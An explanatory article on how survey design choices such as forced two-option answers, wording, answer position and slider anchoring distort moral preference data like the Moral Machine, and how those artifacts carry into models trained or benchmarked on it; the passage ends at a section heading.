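# How survey design artifacts in large moral preference datasets pass into trained models

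## What is a moral preference dataset, and how was the Moral Machine built?

A moral preference dataset is a collection of people's answers to moral questions. Researchers use these datasets to describe what people think, or to train models to predict or imitate their judgments. The best-known example comes from the Moral Machine, a website where about 2.3 million visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail.

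The answers in any such dataset depend on both the respondents' moral views and the survey instrument, meaning the wording, answer options, order, layout and instructions. A survey artifact is a pattern in the answers that comes from how researchers asked the question or whom they asked, rather than from the views they set out to measure. A model trained on these answers has only the answers to learn from, so it can learn the artifacts along with the views.

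### Why researchers collect moral judgments at scale

The Moral Machine was built to find out how the public expects self-driving cars to behave in unavoidable crashes. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Moral Machine experiment* that even if ethicists agreed on an answer, it would be useless if the public disliked it and refused to use the cars. An ordinary survey can test whether people would rather save many lives than few, or young people rather than old ones. But a dozen such preferences combine into millions of possible scenarios, and comparing countries requires enough respondents in each. The researchers therefore collected responses through a website open to everyone.

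The Moral Machine was meant, at least at first, to record people's opinions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) cites Awad on this point and objects to later proposals to aggregate the same answers and use the result as a standard for making decisions. One of these proposals produced a voting system trained on Moral Machine data.

Researchers have since used the data to evaluate language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 model configurations and scored each by its distance from the human averages of 2018. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) treats the human answers as the "ground truth" for alignment. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, applied the data outside driving. They had four models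 decide whom a robot in a care home, a classroom or a hotel should help first, and used preferences from the car-crash data as the benchmark. Under any of these benchmarks, an artifact in the human data becomes part of what a model must match to score well.

There are four main types of moral preference dataset. One comes from trolley-style platforms, such as the Moral Machine, which are named after the philosophers' puzzle about a runaway tram. In resource-allocation surveys, respondents decide who gets something scarce; a typical item has them choose which of two patients, who differ in age and drinking habits, gets the one available kidney. Labelled text consists of short descriptions of conduct that crowdworkers have marked as right or wrong, as in the ETHICS benchmark. The fourth type is ratings of language model outputs, where a person picks the better of two chatbot replies, as in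 Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which scores a language model's outputs while the language model is being trained.

### Disagreement, error and artifact

Answers to a moral question vary for three reasons, which are easier to distinguish with an invented example. A hundred people decide which of two patients, aged 30 and 70, should get the last dose of a drug. Sixty believe it should go to the younger patient and forty to the older.

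If everyone reports their belief faithfully, the count is 60 to 40 in favor of the younger patient. This split reflects real disagreement, and the same 60 people would choose the younger patient if asked again the next day.

If each person answers wrongly one time in ten, through haste or a misread screen, then on average 54 of the sixty still choose the younger patient and 4 of the forty do so by mistake, which makes 58. This error is random, so if the question is repeated, about 18 of the 100 people give a different answer (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18), although nobody has changed their mind. Random errors move the result towards an even split, and a bigger sample only estimates the 58 more precisely. But a researcher who learns the error rate from the repeated question can use it to recover the original 60.

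An artifact is harder to detect. Suppose there are no slips, but 20 of the 100 people click whatever is on the left without reading. Twelve of them would have favoured the younger patient and eight the older. The count for the younger patient rises from 60 to 68 if that patient is always on the left, but falls to 48 if the older patient is, so that most people appear to favour the older patient.

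| What is at work | Choose the younger patient | Switch on a second asking |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 60 | 0 |
| Disagreement and 10% slips | 58 | 18 |
| Disagreement and left-clicking, younger patient on the left | 68 | 0 |
| Disagreement and left-clicking, older patient on the left | 48 | 0 |

In the rows with left-clicking, nobody switches, so a check for consistent answers finds nothing wrong. Adding ten million respondents would only make the 68% more precise. Changing the survey design does expose the artifact. If the researchers put the younger patient on the left for a random half of the respondents, the count averages 58, exactly as with the slips, because randomising turns a bias towards one side into a bias towards an even split. This works for any feature that a designer can shuffle, but not for one that is the same for every respondent, such as the lack of an "undecided"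 button.

The example assumes that people hold a view before anyone asks them, which may be false. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, an answer to critics of their method, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can change the results. They wrote that two methods might tap one stable set of preferences in different ways, or might draw out different parts of preferences that are fragmented and not yet settled. If the preferences are unsettled, the difference between 68 and 48 would still be an artifact, but neither number would be a distortion of a true 60, because no true figure would exist.

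### What a visitor to the Moral Machine saw

The Moral Machine site opened in English in June 2016. Between November 2016 and March 2017 the team added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Two bilingual native speakers translated each version from English and back again. The 2018 analysis covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, all made by people who chose to visit the site.

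A visitor to the Moral Machine sees two pictures and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car's brakes have failed. In one picture it stays on course and kills a group of one to five characters, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. Icons represent the characters, with a skull for each death, and the visitor clicks the outcome they find more acceptable. The choice is forced, with no option to answer "equal" or "undecided". A button opens a written description of the scene, but visitors can answer from the icons alone. A computer screen shows both outcomes at once, while a phone screen fits only one at a time.

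A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test species, age, sex, physical fitness, social status and number of characters, with two dilemmas for each of these six dimensions. The thirteenth is completely random. Every dilemma also varies three more dimensions, for a total of nine: whether the car must stay or swerve to spare a given group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

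The cast has 20 members:

- a man, a woman, a pregnant woman and a baby in a stroller
- a boy, a girl, an elderly man and an elderly woman
- a large man, a large woman, a male athlete and a female athlete
- a male executive, a female executive, a male doctor and a female doctor
- a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat

In the published screenshot, a car that stays on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. This has the form of an age dilemma. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the software builds one by first drawing a group size from one to five, here three. It then draws that many pairs, each matching a younger character with an older one of the same sex, and puts the younger members on one side and the older members on the other. Finally, it draws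 who is in the car, what the signal shows and which group dies if the car does nothing.

The other dimensions are built similarly. A fitness dilemma sets large characters against average or athletic ones, and a species dilemma sets pets against humans. For number, the software puts the same group on both sides, then adds one to four characters to one side. The designers had to use more judgment for status. They sorted characters into low social value (the homeless person and the criminal), neutral (the man and the woman) and high (the executives, the doctors and the pregnant woman), and added that these levels reflect widespread perceptions they do not endorse.

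These recipes allow 1,421,927 line-ups of characters. The three circumstances come in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, which makes 25,594,686 possible dilemmas. A visitor will almost never see the same one twice. Number accounts for 1,168,629 of the line-ups and age for only 461, yet each supplies two dilemmas in every session.

Besides the characters, the software randomized the order of the 13 dilemmas and the left or right position of the two outcomes, so people who tended to click left, as in the drug example, would not have skewed the totals. Other features were the same for everybody. Each dilemma had exactly two outcomes, death was certain in both, and respondents knew for certain who the characters were, such as whether a figure on the crossing was a child. Awad and colleagues call these certainties technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable. Because these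 certainties never vary, comparisons within the data cannot show how they affected the answers.

### From clicks to average effects

Suppose a visitor facing the dilemma in the screenshot spares the passengers. The visitor may have wanted to save the younger group, but that group was also inside the car, and the other group was breaking the law. Researchers cannot separate these reasons from a single click, but they can from millions of clicks on dilemmas that vary at random. In other dilemmas the older group is in the car, or nobody is breaking the law, and across the whole set these factors balance out between young and old. A survey in which people choose between options that vary at random on several attributes is called a conjoint experiment.

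The quantity that researchers usually take from it is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the chance that respondents choose an option when one attribute changes. In the Moral Machine the relevant event is sparing a group, so for age:

AMCE = P(respondents spare the group, given that it is the younger one) − P(respondents spare the group, given that it is the older one)

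with both probabilities averaged over everything else that varied. To compute it, Awad and colleagues turned each dilemma into two rows of data, one per group, and recorded whether the visitor spared that group. They then ran a simple linear regression of that yes-or-no result on the attribute, with weights to correct for circumstances that the software showed more often than others.

The method assumes that a person's answer does not depend on where in the session a dilemma comes, that it does not depend on which outcome is on which side, and that the attributes are random. The team had shuffled both the order of the dilemmas and the sides of the outcomes, so they could check the first two assumptions. They recomputed the nine effects separately for each of the 13 places in the session, and again for left and right. The estimates were close to one another and always in the same direction.

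An AMCE runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that the attribute has no systematic effect on the decision (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*). *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine values. The last column of the table gives the favoured group's share, which is roughly (1 + AMCE) / 2 because exactly one of the two groups survives and their probabilities add up to one.

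| Favoured outcome | Alternative | AMCE | Favoured in 100 dilemmas (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare humans | Spare pets | 0.58 | 79 |
| Spare more characters | Spare fewer | 0.51 | 75.5 |
| Spare the younger | Spare the older | 0.49 | 74.5 |
| Spare lawful pedestrians | Spare unlawful ones | 0.35 | 67.5 |
| Spare higher status | Spare lower status | 0.35 | 67.5 |
| Spare the fit | Spare the large | 0.16 | 58 |
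| Spare women | Spare men | 0.12 | 56 |
| Spare pedestrians | Spare passengers | 0.10 | 55 |
| Stay on course | Swerve | 0.06 | 53 |

The age figure of 0.49 therefore means that younger groups were spared about 74.5% of the time and older groups about 25.5%, a gap of 49 percentage points. It does not estimate how many people prefer to spare the young, because the AMCE would be about the same whether three quarters of respondents spared the younger group every time or every respondent did so three times out of four. "Younger" is also relative, since the age dilemmas compare children with adults as well as adults with the elderly.

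Rescaled AMCEs can be misread in a different way, because a score of 0 does not mean indifference. The Moral Machine website converts each country's AMCE to a scale from 0 to 1, on which Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more characters. Ng and Kasneci trace this score back to an AMCE of 0.374, the weakest of 130 countries, which still means choosing the larger group about 69 times in 100.

Awad and colleagues contrasted the age effect with the position of the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which in 2017 ruled out any distinction by age. They warned that regulators who give children no special status should expect a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. The size of the effect matters to this argument as well as its direction. The reported standard error for age is 0.0008, which looks very precise, but a standard error measures only the chance variation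 that a larger sample would shrink. An artifact that affects everybody alike, such as left-clicking in the drug example, would not increase it.

An example in the supplement shows how much the size of an effect depends on design. In the data behind the main results, the age dilemmas always set younger against older, and likewise for species, sex, fitness and status. The team later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the analysis. Awad and colleagues expect that all five effects would have halved if such dilemmas had made up half the data. When both groups are young, a young group survives half the time whatever people think. Averaging that 50% with the 74.5% survival rate for young groups in the original dilemmas gives about 62%. The same calculation for old groups gives about 38%, so the age effect drops from 0.49 to about 0.25.

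The effect for number would stay at 0.51, and the effect for lawful crossing would grow. Species would fall to 0.29, moving from first place to below lawful crossing. Awad and colleagues reasonably excluded the extra dilemmas because including them would make comparisons between the nine attributes unfair. Still, the paper's ranking depends on both respondents' views and the pairing rule, so it could change even if no respondent changed their mind.

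### A model of a single choice

An AMCE summarises millions of decisions. It does not say what people would choose in a particular new dilemma, and anyone who wants a machine to decide needs that prediction. The usual tool is a random utility model. Each option has a score, the person adds a random error to each score, and the option with the higher total wins. The person picks A over B when A's lead in score is larger than whatever advantage the errors happen to give B, which leads to the formula

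P(A over B) = F(score A − score B)

F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. Its exact shape depends on how the errors are distributed. The logistic curve, F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), gives the Bradley-Terry model, and the cumulative normal curve gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

Suppose a car must hit either one girl or two elderly men. In this example, with made-up weights, each human life counts for 1, being a child adds 0.8 and being elderly subtracts 0.3. Sparing the girl then scores 1.8, and sparing the two men scores 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The logistic curve converts the difference of 0.4 into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.60, so the model predicts that 60 people in 100 will spare the girl.

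Researchers start with the choices and estimate the weights that make those choices most likely. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) does this with Moral Machine data, treating each dilemma as a trade-off between values along a few abstract moral dimensions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes the result as the utility that respondents implicitly give to each characteristic of a victim. It objects that respondents may be acting on personal desire or prejudice, in which case the inferred utilities have no moral authority.

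Even setting that objection aside, one pooled answer per person is not enough to separate disagreement from error. The 40 people who chose the two men may disagree with the other 60 or may have slipped, and F covers both. The model also has no term for an artifact. In the drug example, the unbiased count of 60 to 40 gives the younger patient a lead of ln(60/40) = 0.41 in score. If the younger patient is always on the left, the count is 68 to 32 and the fitted lead is 0.75. If the older patient is always on the left, the fitted lead is −0.08. Fitting can adjust only the patients' scores, so a habit of clicking on the left changes them as if it were a judgment about whose life matters more.

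## What does a forced choice between two outcomes hide?

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to answer that a car should ignore age. To find out how many would have chosen that answer, researchers have to run a new survey that offers a third option to some respondents but not to others.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), the critics whom the Moral Machine team answered that year, reported this kind of survey in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They dropped the pictures and asked about policy directly. For age, they described two ways to program a self-driving car, one that kills children to save elderly people and one that kills elderly people to save children. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, could pick only one of these two. The rest could also choose a car that would "treat the lives of children and elderly people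 equally". The survey had eight such questions, one for each Moral Machine dimension except species. The sample was 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, from panels that roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity.

Respondents given two answers showed the same preferences as the Moral Machine's visitors. When a third answer let respondents treat both sides equally, it was the most common choice on every question except whether to save more people or fewer. About 80% chose it for age. For gender, 87.7% of those given two answers chose to save women, while 97.9% of those given three wanted the car to treat men and women equally.

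The equality answer might have been popular only because it did not mention killing. To check, Bigman and Gray repeated the three-answer version with 843 Americans and a new third answer, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obey the law.

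In their last study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One made decisions based only on the structure of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other also used features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents, but this was also a forced choice between two packages. A respondent who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled by discrimination against the homeless could not choose a car that used age and ignored status. So the 89.9% does not show how many people object to cars using age in particular.

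Bigman and Gray also asked readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between Black and white victims. They argued that the totals could well reveal a racial bias, but would not show that people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad and colleagues defended the two-answer design. Their method weighs moral priorities against each other, whereas the policy questions take each one in isolation. Since every dilemma involved at least two dimensions, a visitor who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and choose based on another, such as which group was crossing legally. If millions of people had done this, the age effect would have been about zero and age would have ranked last among the nine dimensions, but it ranked third.

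Awad and colleagues also objected to the wording of the first study. Both unequal answers contain the word "kill" and the equality answer does not, which makes equality more attractive on the surface. An equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They placed the second study's wording between these two extremes, and pointed out that it cut the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Because the shift is so large, no single percentage from these surveys measures the share of the public that wants equal treatment. The wording does not explain all of the support for equality, though, because more than nine people in ten still chose to ignore gender when the answer mentioned killing.

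The reply also contained new data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors who volunteered to help explain their decisions saw a page with nine sliders. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. A visitor who thought age should not count could drag it to the middle, which had no text and so no loaded words. Awad and colleagues report the final positions for 585,531 users.

On the four dimensions with strong effects in the main data (species, number, age and lawfulness), visitors' slider answers clearly favored the same side as their clicks, and the middle was not the most common position. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, which all had weak effects in the main data. Slider answers and clicks clearly differed only on social status, where visitors had spared high-status characters in the dilemmas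 but chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues concluded that the clicks may reveal an implicit bias, and that the same people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, which the site worked out from the dilemmas the user had just answered. People who adjust a value from a starting point tend to stop too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The slider answers may therefore be too close to the estimates from the forced choices. Those estimates were also based on few answers. A session had only two age dilemmas, so a user who ignored age would spare the younger group in both one time in four by chance. After doing so, that user would probably have found the age slider already set towards the young.

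More than 99% of these users moved at least one slider, but that is weak evidence about any particular slider. The number who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so about two thirds of users left the least-used slider at its estimate. They may have agreed with the estimate or not bothered to change it. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider with only the users who had moved it, which they call a stronger test, and found the same pattern. This excludes users who ignored the slider, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, because a user who dragged a slider halfway to the middle may still have stopped before reaching their actual preference. Starting the sliders at random positions would have settled whether anchoring affected the results.

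The timing of the slider survey adds a complication. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the site offered the survey to some users before their results page and to others after it, when they had already seen a summary of their own choices next to other people's.

Anchoring would make the slider answers agree with the clicks more than they otherwise would. Users moved away from a starting point that tended to favour high status, so the finding on status is fairly safe. The agreement on age is less secure, because anchoring could explain some of it.

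### What a 60 to 40 split can mean

Suppose 80% of people think age should not determine who is saved, and pick at random when forced to choose. The other 20% always save the young. The younger group then survives in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of the dilemmas. The same 60 to 40 split would appear if everyone leaned weakly towards the young.

| Population | Younger group survives | AMCE | Switch on a second asking |
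|---|---|---|---|
| 80% ignore age and pick at random, 20% always save the young | 60% | 0.20 | 40% |
| Everybody saves the young six times in ten | 60% | 0.20 | 48% |
| 60% always save the young, 40% always save the old | 60% | 0.20 | 0% |

People who want a car to ignore age outnumber the rest by four to one in the first row, and there are none in the last. Asking everyone the same question again would identify the last population but would barely separate the first two. Moral Machine visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice, so a model fitted to their answers can learn only from the 60 to 40 split.

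The arithmetic also weakens the argument that visitors could simply have ignored age. If a share p of people always save the young and the rest choose at random, the younger group survives in p + (1 − p)/2 of the dilemmas and the AMCE is p. The Moral Machine's age effect of 0.49 could then come from 49% who always save the young and 51% who ignore age. The effect ranks near the top, which rules out that almost everyone ignored age, but a narrow majority still could have.

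All three populations in the table have the same AMCE because the measure combines the share of people who hold a preference with the strength of that preference, meaning how often it wins against other considerations. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that the AMCE can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, even when every respondent is perfectly rational. After *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* proposed the measure in 2014 and applied it to voting and to attitudes towards immigrants, researchers often wrongly described the results as what the majority wants.

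The AMCE can favour the young even when most people would spare the older group, other things being equal. Suppose every dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, and a coin toss decides for each group whether it is crossing legally. Of every 100 people, 40 always spare the younger group. The other 60 spare whichever group is crossing legally, and spare the older group if both or neither are. The two groups differ in legality in half of the dilemmas, and the younger group is the lawful one in half of those, so the 60 spare it a quarter of the time. Overall, the younger group is spared in 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55 of the dilemmas and the older group in 0.45, which gives an AMCE of 0.10 in favour of the young.

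*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE on the grounds that elections almost never involve comparisons in which everything else is equal, so the majority's preference in such a comparison is of limited interest. Election scholars want to know how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and the AMCE measures that, however varied or strong the voters' preferences are. In the invented case, the younger groups do get 55% of the "votes".

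That defence works for elections because voters have to pick a candidate. It would apply to self-driving cars only if the public voted on crashes one by one. A regulator is more likely to ask whether a rule that uses age would be acceptable at all. The regulator would then need to know how many people object to the rule, which the AMCE does not measure.

### What undecided people do when they have to choose

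The 60 to 40 example assumes that people who reject age pick at random, but Bigman and Gray's gender figures show how wrong that assumption can be. If the 97.9% who wanted equal treatment had picked at random when given only two answers, at most 51% of respondents would have saved women, but 87.7% did. Most people evidently had a preference they used to break the tie, although almost none of them wanted a car to use it. The Moral Machine's figure is much lower, at about 56%, probably in part because its dilemmas usually gave people other grounds for choosing.

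The result changes if the people who want the car to ignore age share a tie-breaker. If three quarters of them favour the young when they have to choose, the younger group survives in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 of the dilemmas, even though 80% of people still want the car to ignore age. A forced choice can therefore dilute a preference towards an even split, but it can also turn a leaning that people would rather not act on into an apparent preference.

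*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption of random picking by asking each respondent 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. Sixty respondents had to choose a patient. Another 62 could instead "flip a coin", and they did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30%).

If undecided people pick at random when they can't choose a coin flip, splitting the coin flips evenly between the two patients should reproduce the forced result. An even split gives the more popular patient 77% of the votes, but that patient got 83% in the forced group. Discarding the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods on statistical tests. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the figures imply that about 71 of every 100 responses that would have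 been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose.

In one comparison, the two patients were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When people could flip a coin instead, most did. A forced-choice dataset would record a strong preference for the lighter drinker. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that forcing a choice is itself biased against people who drink more than average.

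They also extended the random utility model by giving the coin its own score. In the simplest version, a patient's score is their lead over the other patient, and the coin's score is a fixed threshold, so people flip the coin when the lead is small. The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all three answers. Suppose the younger patient leads by 0.5 and the threshold is 1. The scores are then 0.5 for the younger patient, −0.5 for the older and 1 for the coin, which gives probabilities of 33%, 12% and 55%.

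When the coin-flip option is removed, McElfresh and colleagues allow for two reactions from a person who would have used it. The person may repeat the judgment until they settle on a patient, and the younger one then gets 73% of the choices. Or they may pick at random, and the younger one gets 60%. The person's values are the same in both cases, so the forced-choice data depend partly on how people resolve indecision, which is separate from their views on who should get a kidney.

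A larger survey, with 40 comparisons per person, suggested that people choose the coin flip for different reasons. Of the 106 people who used it at least once, 29 were best fitted by a model in which people flip because the patients are too similar, 22 by one in which they flip because both patients have strong claims, and 30 by a general-purpose neural network, which doesn't identify a reason. It is therefore hard to count a coin flip as half a vote for each side, since only some of the people who flip regard the patients as equal.

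*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also offered language models the option of flipping a coin. The models used it far less than people did, and they still rarely declined to choose when the study replaced the coin flip with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". A test with only two answers would not have shown this difference between people and models.

### What equal treatment would mean for a car

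Unlike a coin flip to decide who gets a kidney, the answer "treat their lives equally" does not determine whom a self-driving car hits. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that most people who choose this answer want impartiality, which only means that personal characteristics play no part in the decision. The car still needs a further rule. If it is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, a rule of never swerving kills the woman, while a random rule gives both the same chance of survival. Both rules ignore gender, but only the random one treats the two people equally in any fuller sense.

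Their survey replaced the vague answer with definite rules. The 102 respondents chose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. They saw each pair three times, each time with a different rule as the third answer: do nothing, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Doing nothing was the most popular rule, with 76% choosing it over either victim, compared with 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating.

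Respondents' answers depended more on the type of victim than on the rule. They chose an impartial rule 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age. In the other 59% of answers about age, they wanted to save the child. Paulo and colleagues compare the 41% with 77.3% and 61.1% in the two surveys of 2020, but warn that the designs are too different for a strict comparison. The sample of 102 people is also small. Still, support for impartiality on age fell each time the third answer became more explicit about what the car would do. On gender it fell much less, from 97.9% to 92.6% to 90%.

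The missing answer therefore affects some of the Moral Machine's results more than others. Most people appear to want cars to ignore gender and status, and the forced choice made their tie-breakers look like a public preference. Many people do want cars to save children, but whether they are a majority depends on how the survey words the alternative.

### Other kinds of third answer

A survey in November 2021 changed several features of the Moral Machine at once. The 406 respondents each judged eight dilemmas, drawn more realistically and shown from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker. Some respondents had only 15 seconds per dilemma. The dilemmas varied the number of people and the colour of the traffic light, and left out age, gender and status. Respondents could answer "no preference", and 18.9% of the 3,158 answers were of this kind. In 62.5% of answers, respondents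 wanted the car to swerve and spare the pedestrians, and in 18.6% they wanted it to stay in its lane. The time limit made respondents more likely to choose swerving, while the viewpoint made no clear difference.

The 18.9% confirms that people will use such an answer even when the choice doesn't involve anyone's personal features. But every respondent had the third answer, so there is no comparison group to show where those votes would have gone without it. "No preference" also differs in meaning from "treat them equally". A person who firmly believes that cars should ignore age does have a preference, and so might well not choose "no preference".

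In the Moral Machine, somebody dies whatever the visitor does. Most moral problems allow more than two responses, and a person may dislike both answers because a better one exists. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, some drawn from film plots and others about decisions an AI system might face. One option was a compromise that kept part of what each side wanted. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options overlooked. Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers used the most common answer.

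People preferred one of the added options in about 61% of the dilemmas, and chose the compromise more often than the reframing. The values behind their choices also shifted. In the dilemmas about AI systems, people moved away from options that expressed protection and justice and towards ones that expressed freedom and cooperation. A researcher who inferred people's values from the two-option answers would have reached somewhat different conclusions.

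The added options had to be realistic, ethically defensible and less one-sided than the originals, which makes the result less surprising. Fifteen language models chose an added option in 41% of dilemmas when people had written the options and in 82% when GPT-5 had written them. Human judges did so in 60% and 62%, respectively. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so part of the models' increase may come from the dilemmas rather than from who wrote the options.

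The human evidence is also thin. Only 31 people took part across the two-option and four-option experiments, 27 of them under 30. The 1,535 four-option answers came from a small group who each judged dozens of dilemmas. Because each experiment had different participants, Choi and colleagues compare only the totals, which cannot show whether any individual would have switched from one of the original options to a compromise.

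## How far does the wording of a moral question move the answer?

Two surveys that offer the same options can get different answers if they word the options differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to combat it, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. They described the outcomes as lives saved to 152 students and as deaths to another 155.

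| Description | Certain program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so the certain program and the gamble are the same in both rows. But support for the certain program fell by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

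They explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. People judge an outcome from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that saving n lives is worth √n and losing them −√n. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth only 24.5 / 3 = 8.2, so people prefer the certain program. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

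The shift counts as an artifact because the two versions describe the same consequences. Someone who values certainty should pick the certain program in both versions, and someone who wants everybody to have a chance should gamble in both. A researcher who used only the first version would report that most people prefer certainty, while one who used only the second would report that most prefer to gamble.

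### "Save" and "kill" in other dilemmas

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tried a similar change on dilemmas in which one group of people or another must die. Half of the participants read a version worded in terms of killing and half read a version worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. In the trolley case, for example, pulling the lever saves five people and kills one, and a survey can mention either effect. The wording strongly influenced the answers, and people were more willing to intervene when they read about saving.

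*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this type, with 49,564 participants. It expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When different people read the two versions, d averaged 0.50. For a question on which people are about evenly divided, that is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% choosing an option.

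The published studies probably exaggerate the effect, because small studies that find little are less likely to be published. McDonald and colleagues estimated 93 missing results, added them to balance the published ones, and got a d of 0.22, or roughly 54% against 46%. The correction is partly guesswork, but with or without it, the typical effect is much smaller than the one in the disease problem, where the original 72% and 22% correspond to a d of about 1.35.

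About 85% of the pooled results came from the disease problem or a close variant, so the average is weak evidence about dilemmas without a gamble, such as those in the Moral Machine. The effect was almost exactly the same size online as in person, so these results give no reason to expect a smaller effect on a web platform.

### How many people would have answered differently?

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses the gap between groups shown different versions of a question to estimate how many people would have changed their answer. If 90% of people call an act right in one version and 20% do in another, she infers that 70 people in 100 would have answered differently in the other version. Applying this method to published experiments, she found that on average about 20% of judgments would have changed, although a gap between groups doesn't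 show how many individuals would have changed their answer. She is inclined to think that 80% reliability is enough for people to trust their moral intuitions, at least until they find a reason not to.

However, Demaree-Cotton's 20% figure mainly reflects the order of the questions, which most of those experiments varied. Only four of the 30 statistically significant effects came from wording, all from replacing "you" with a named person, with gaps of 25 to 34 points. She left out the disease problem and the study by Petrinovich and O'Neill because their participants chose what to do and did not judge whether it was right.

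It is also a minimum, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out when one percentage is subtracted from the other. In the disease problem, 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 22% chose it when they were described as deaths, so at least 50% of people would have chosen differently under the other description. The share could be as high as 94% if everyone who chose the certain option under one description would have gambled under the other.

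The same change in wording sometimes moves people's answers in opposite directions. Demaree-Cotton's table includes an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) about shooting one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought the person with the gun was obliged to shoot when that person was "Jim", but only 19% thought so when it was "you". Among philosophers, the figure rose from 9% for "Jim" to 36% for "you". In a sample made up equally of the two groups, the totals would be 31% for "Jim" and 27.5% for "you". With a gap of only 3.5 points, the wording would seem hardly to matter, although at least 30% of the sample would have answered differently under the other wording.

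Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to show both versions to the same people. Their own study of this kind strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. But people also switch answers through carelessness, as in the drug example, so researchers have to subtract those switches before attributing the rest to the wording.

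For trolley and disease scenarios, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found framing effects no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion, or among those who reported expertise on the issues in question. A dataset builder therefore can't remove these effects by keeping only respondents who say their minds are made up. Demaree-Cotton does cite research outside ethics in which framing mattered less for strongly held attitudes.

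### Judging an act and choosing it

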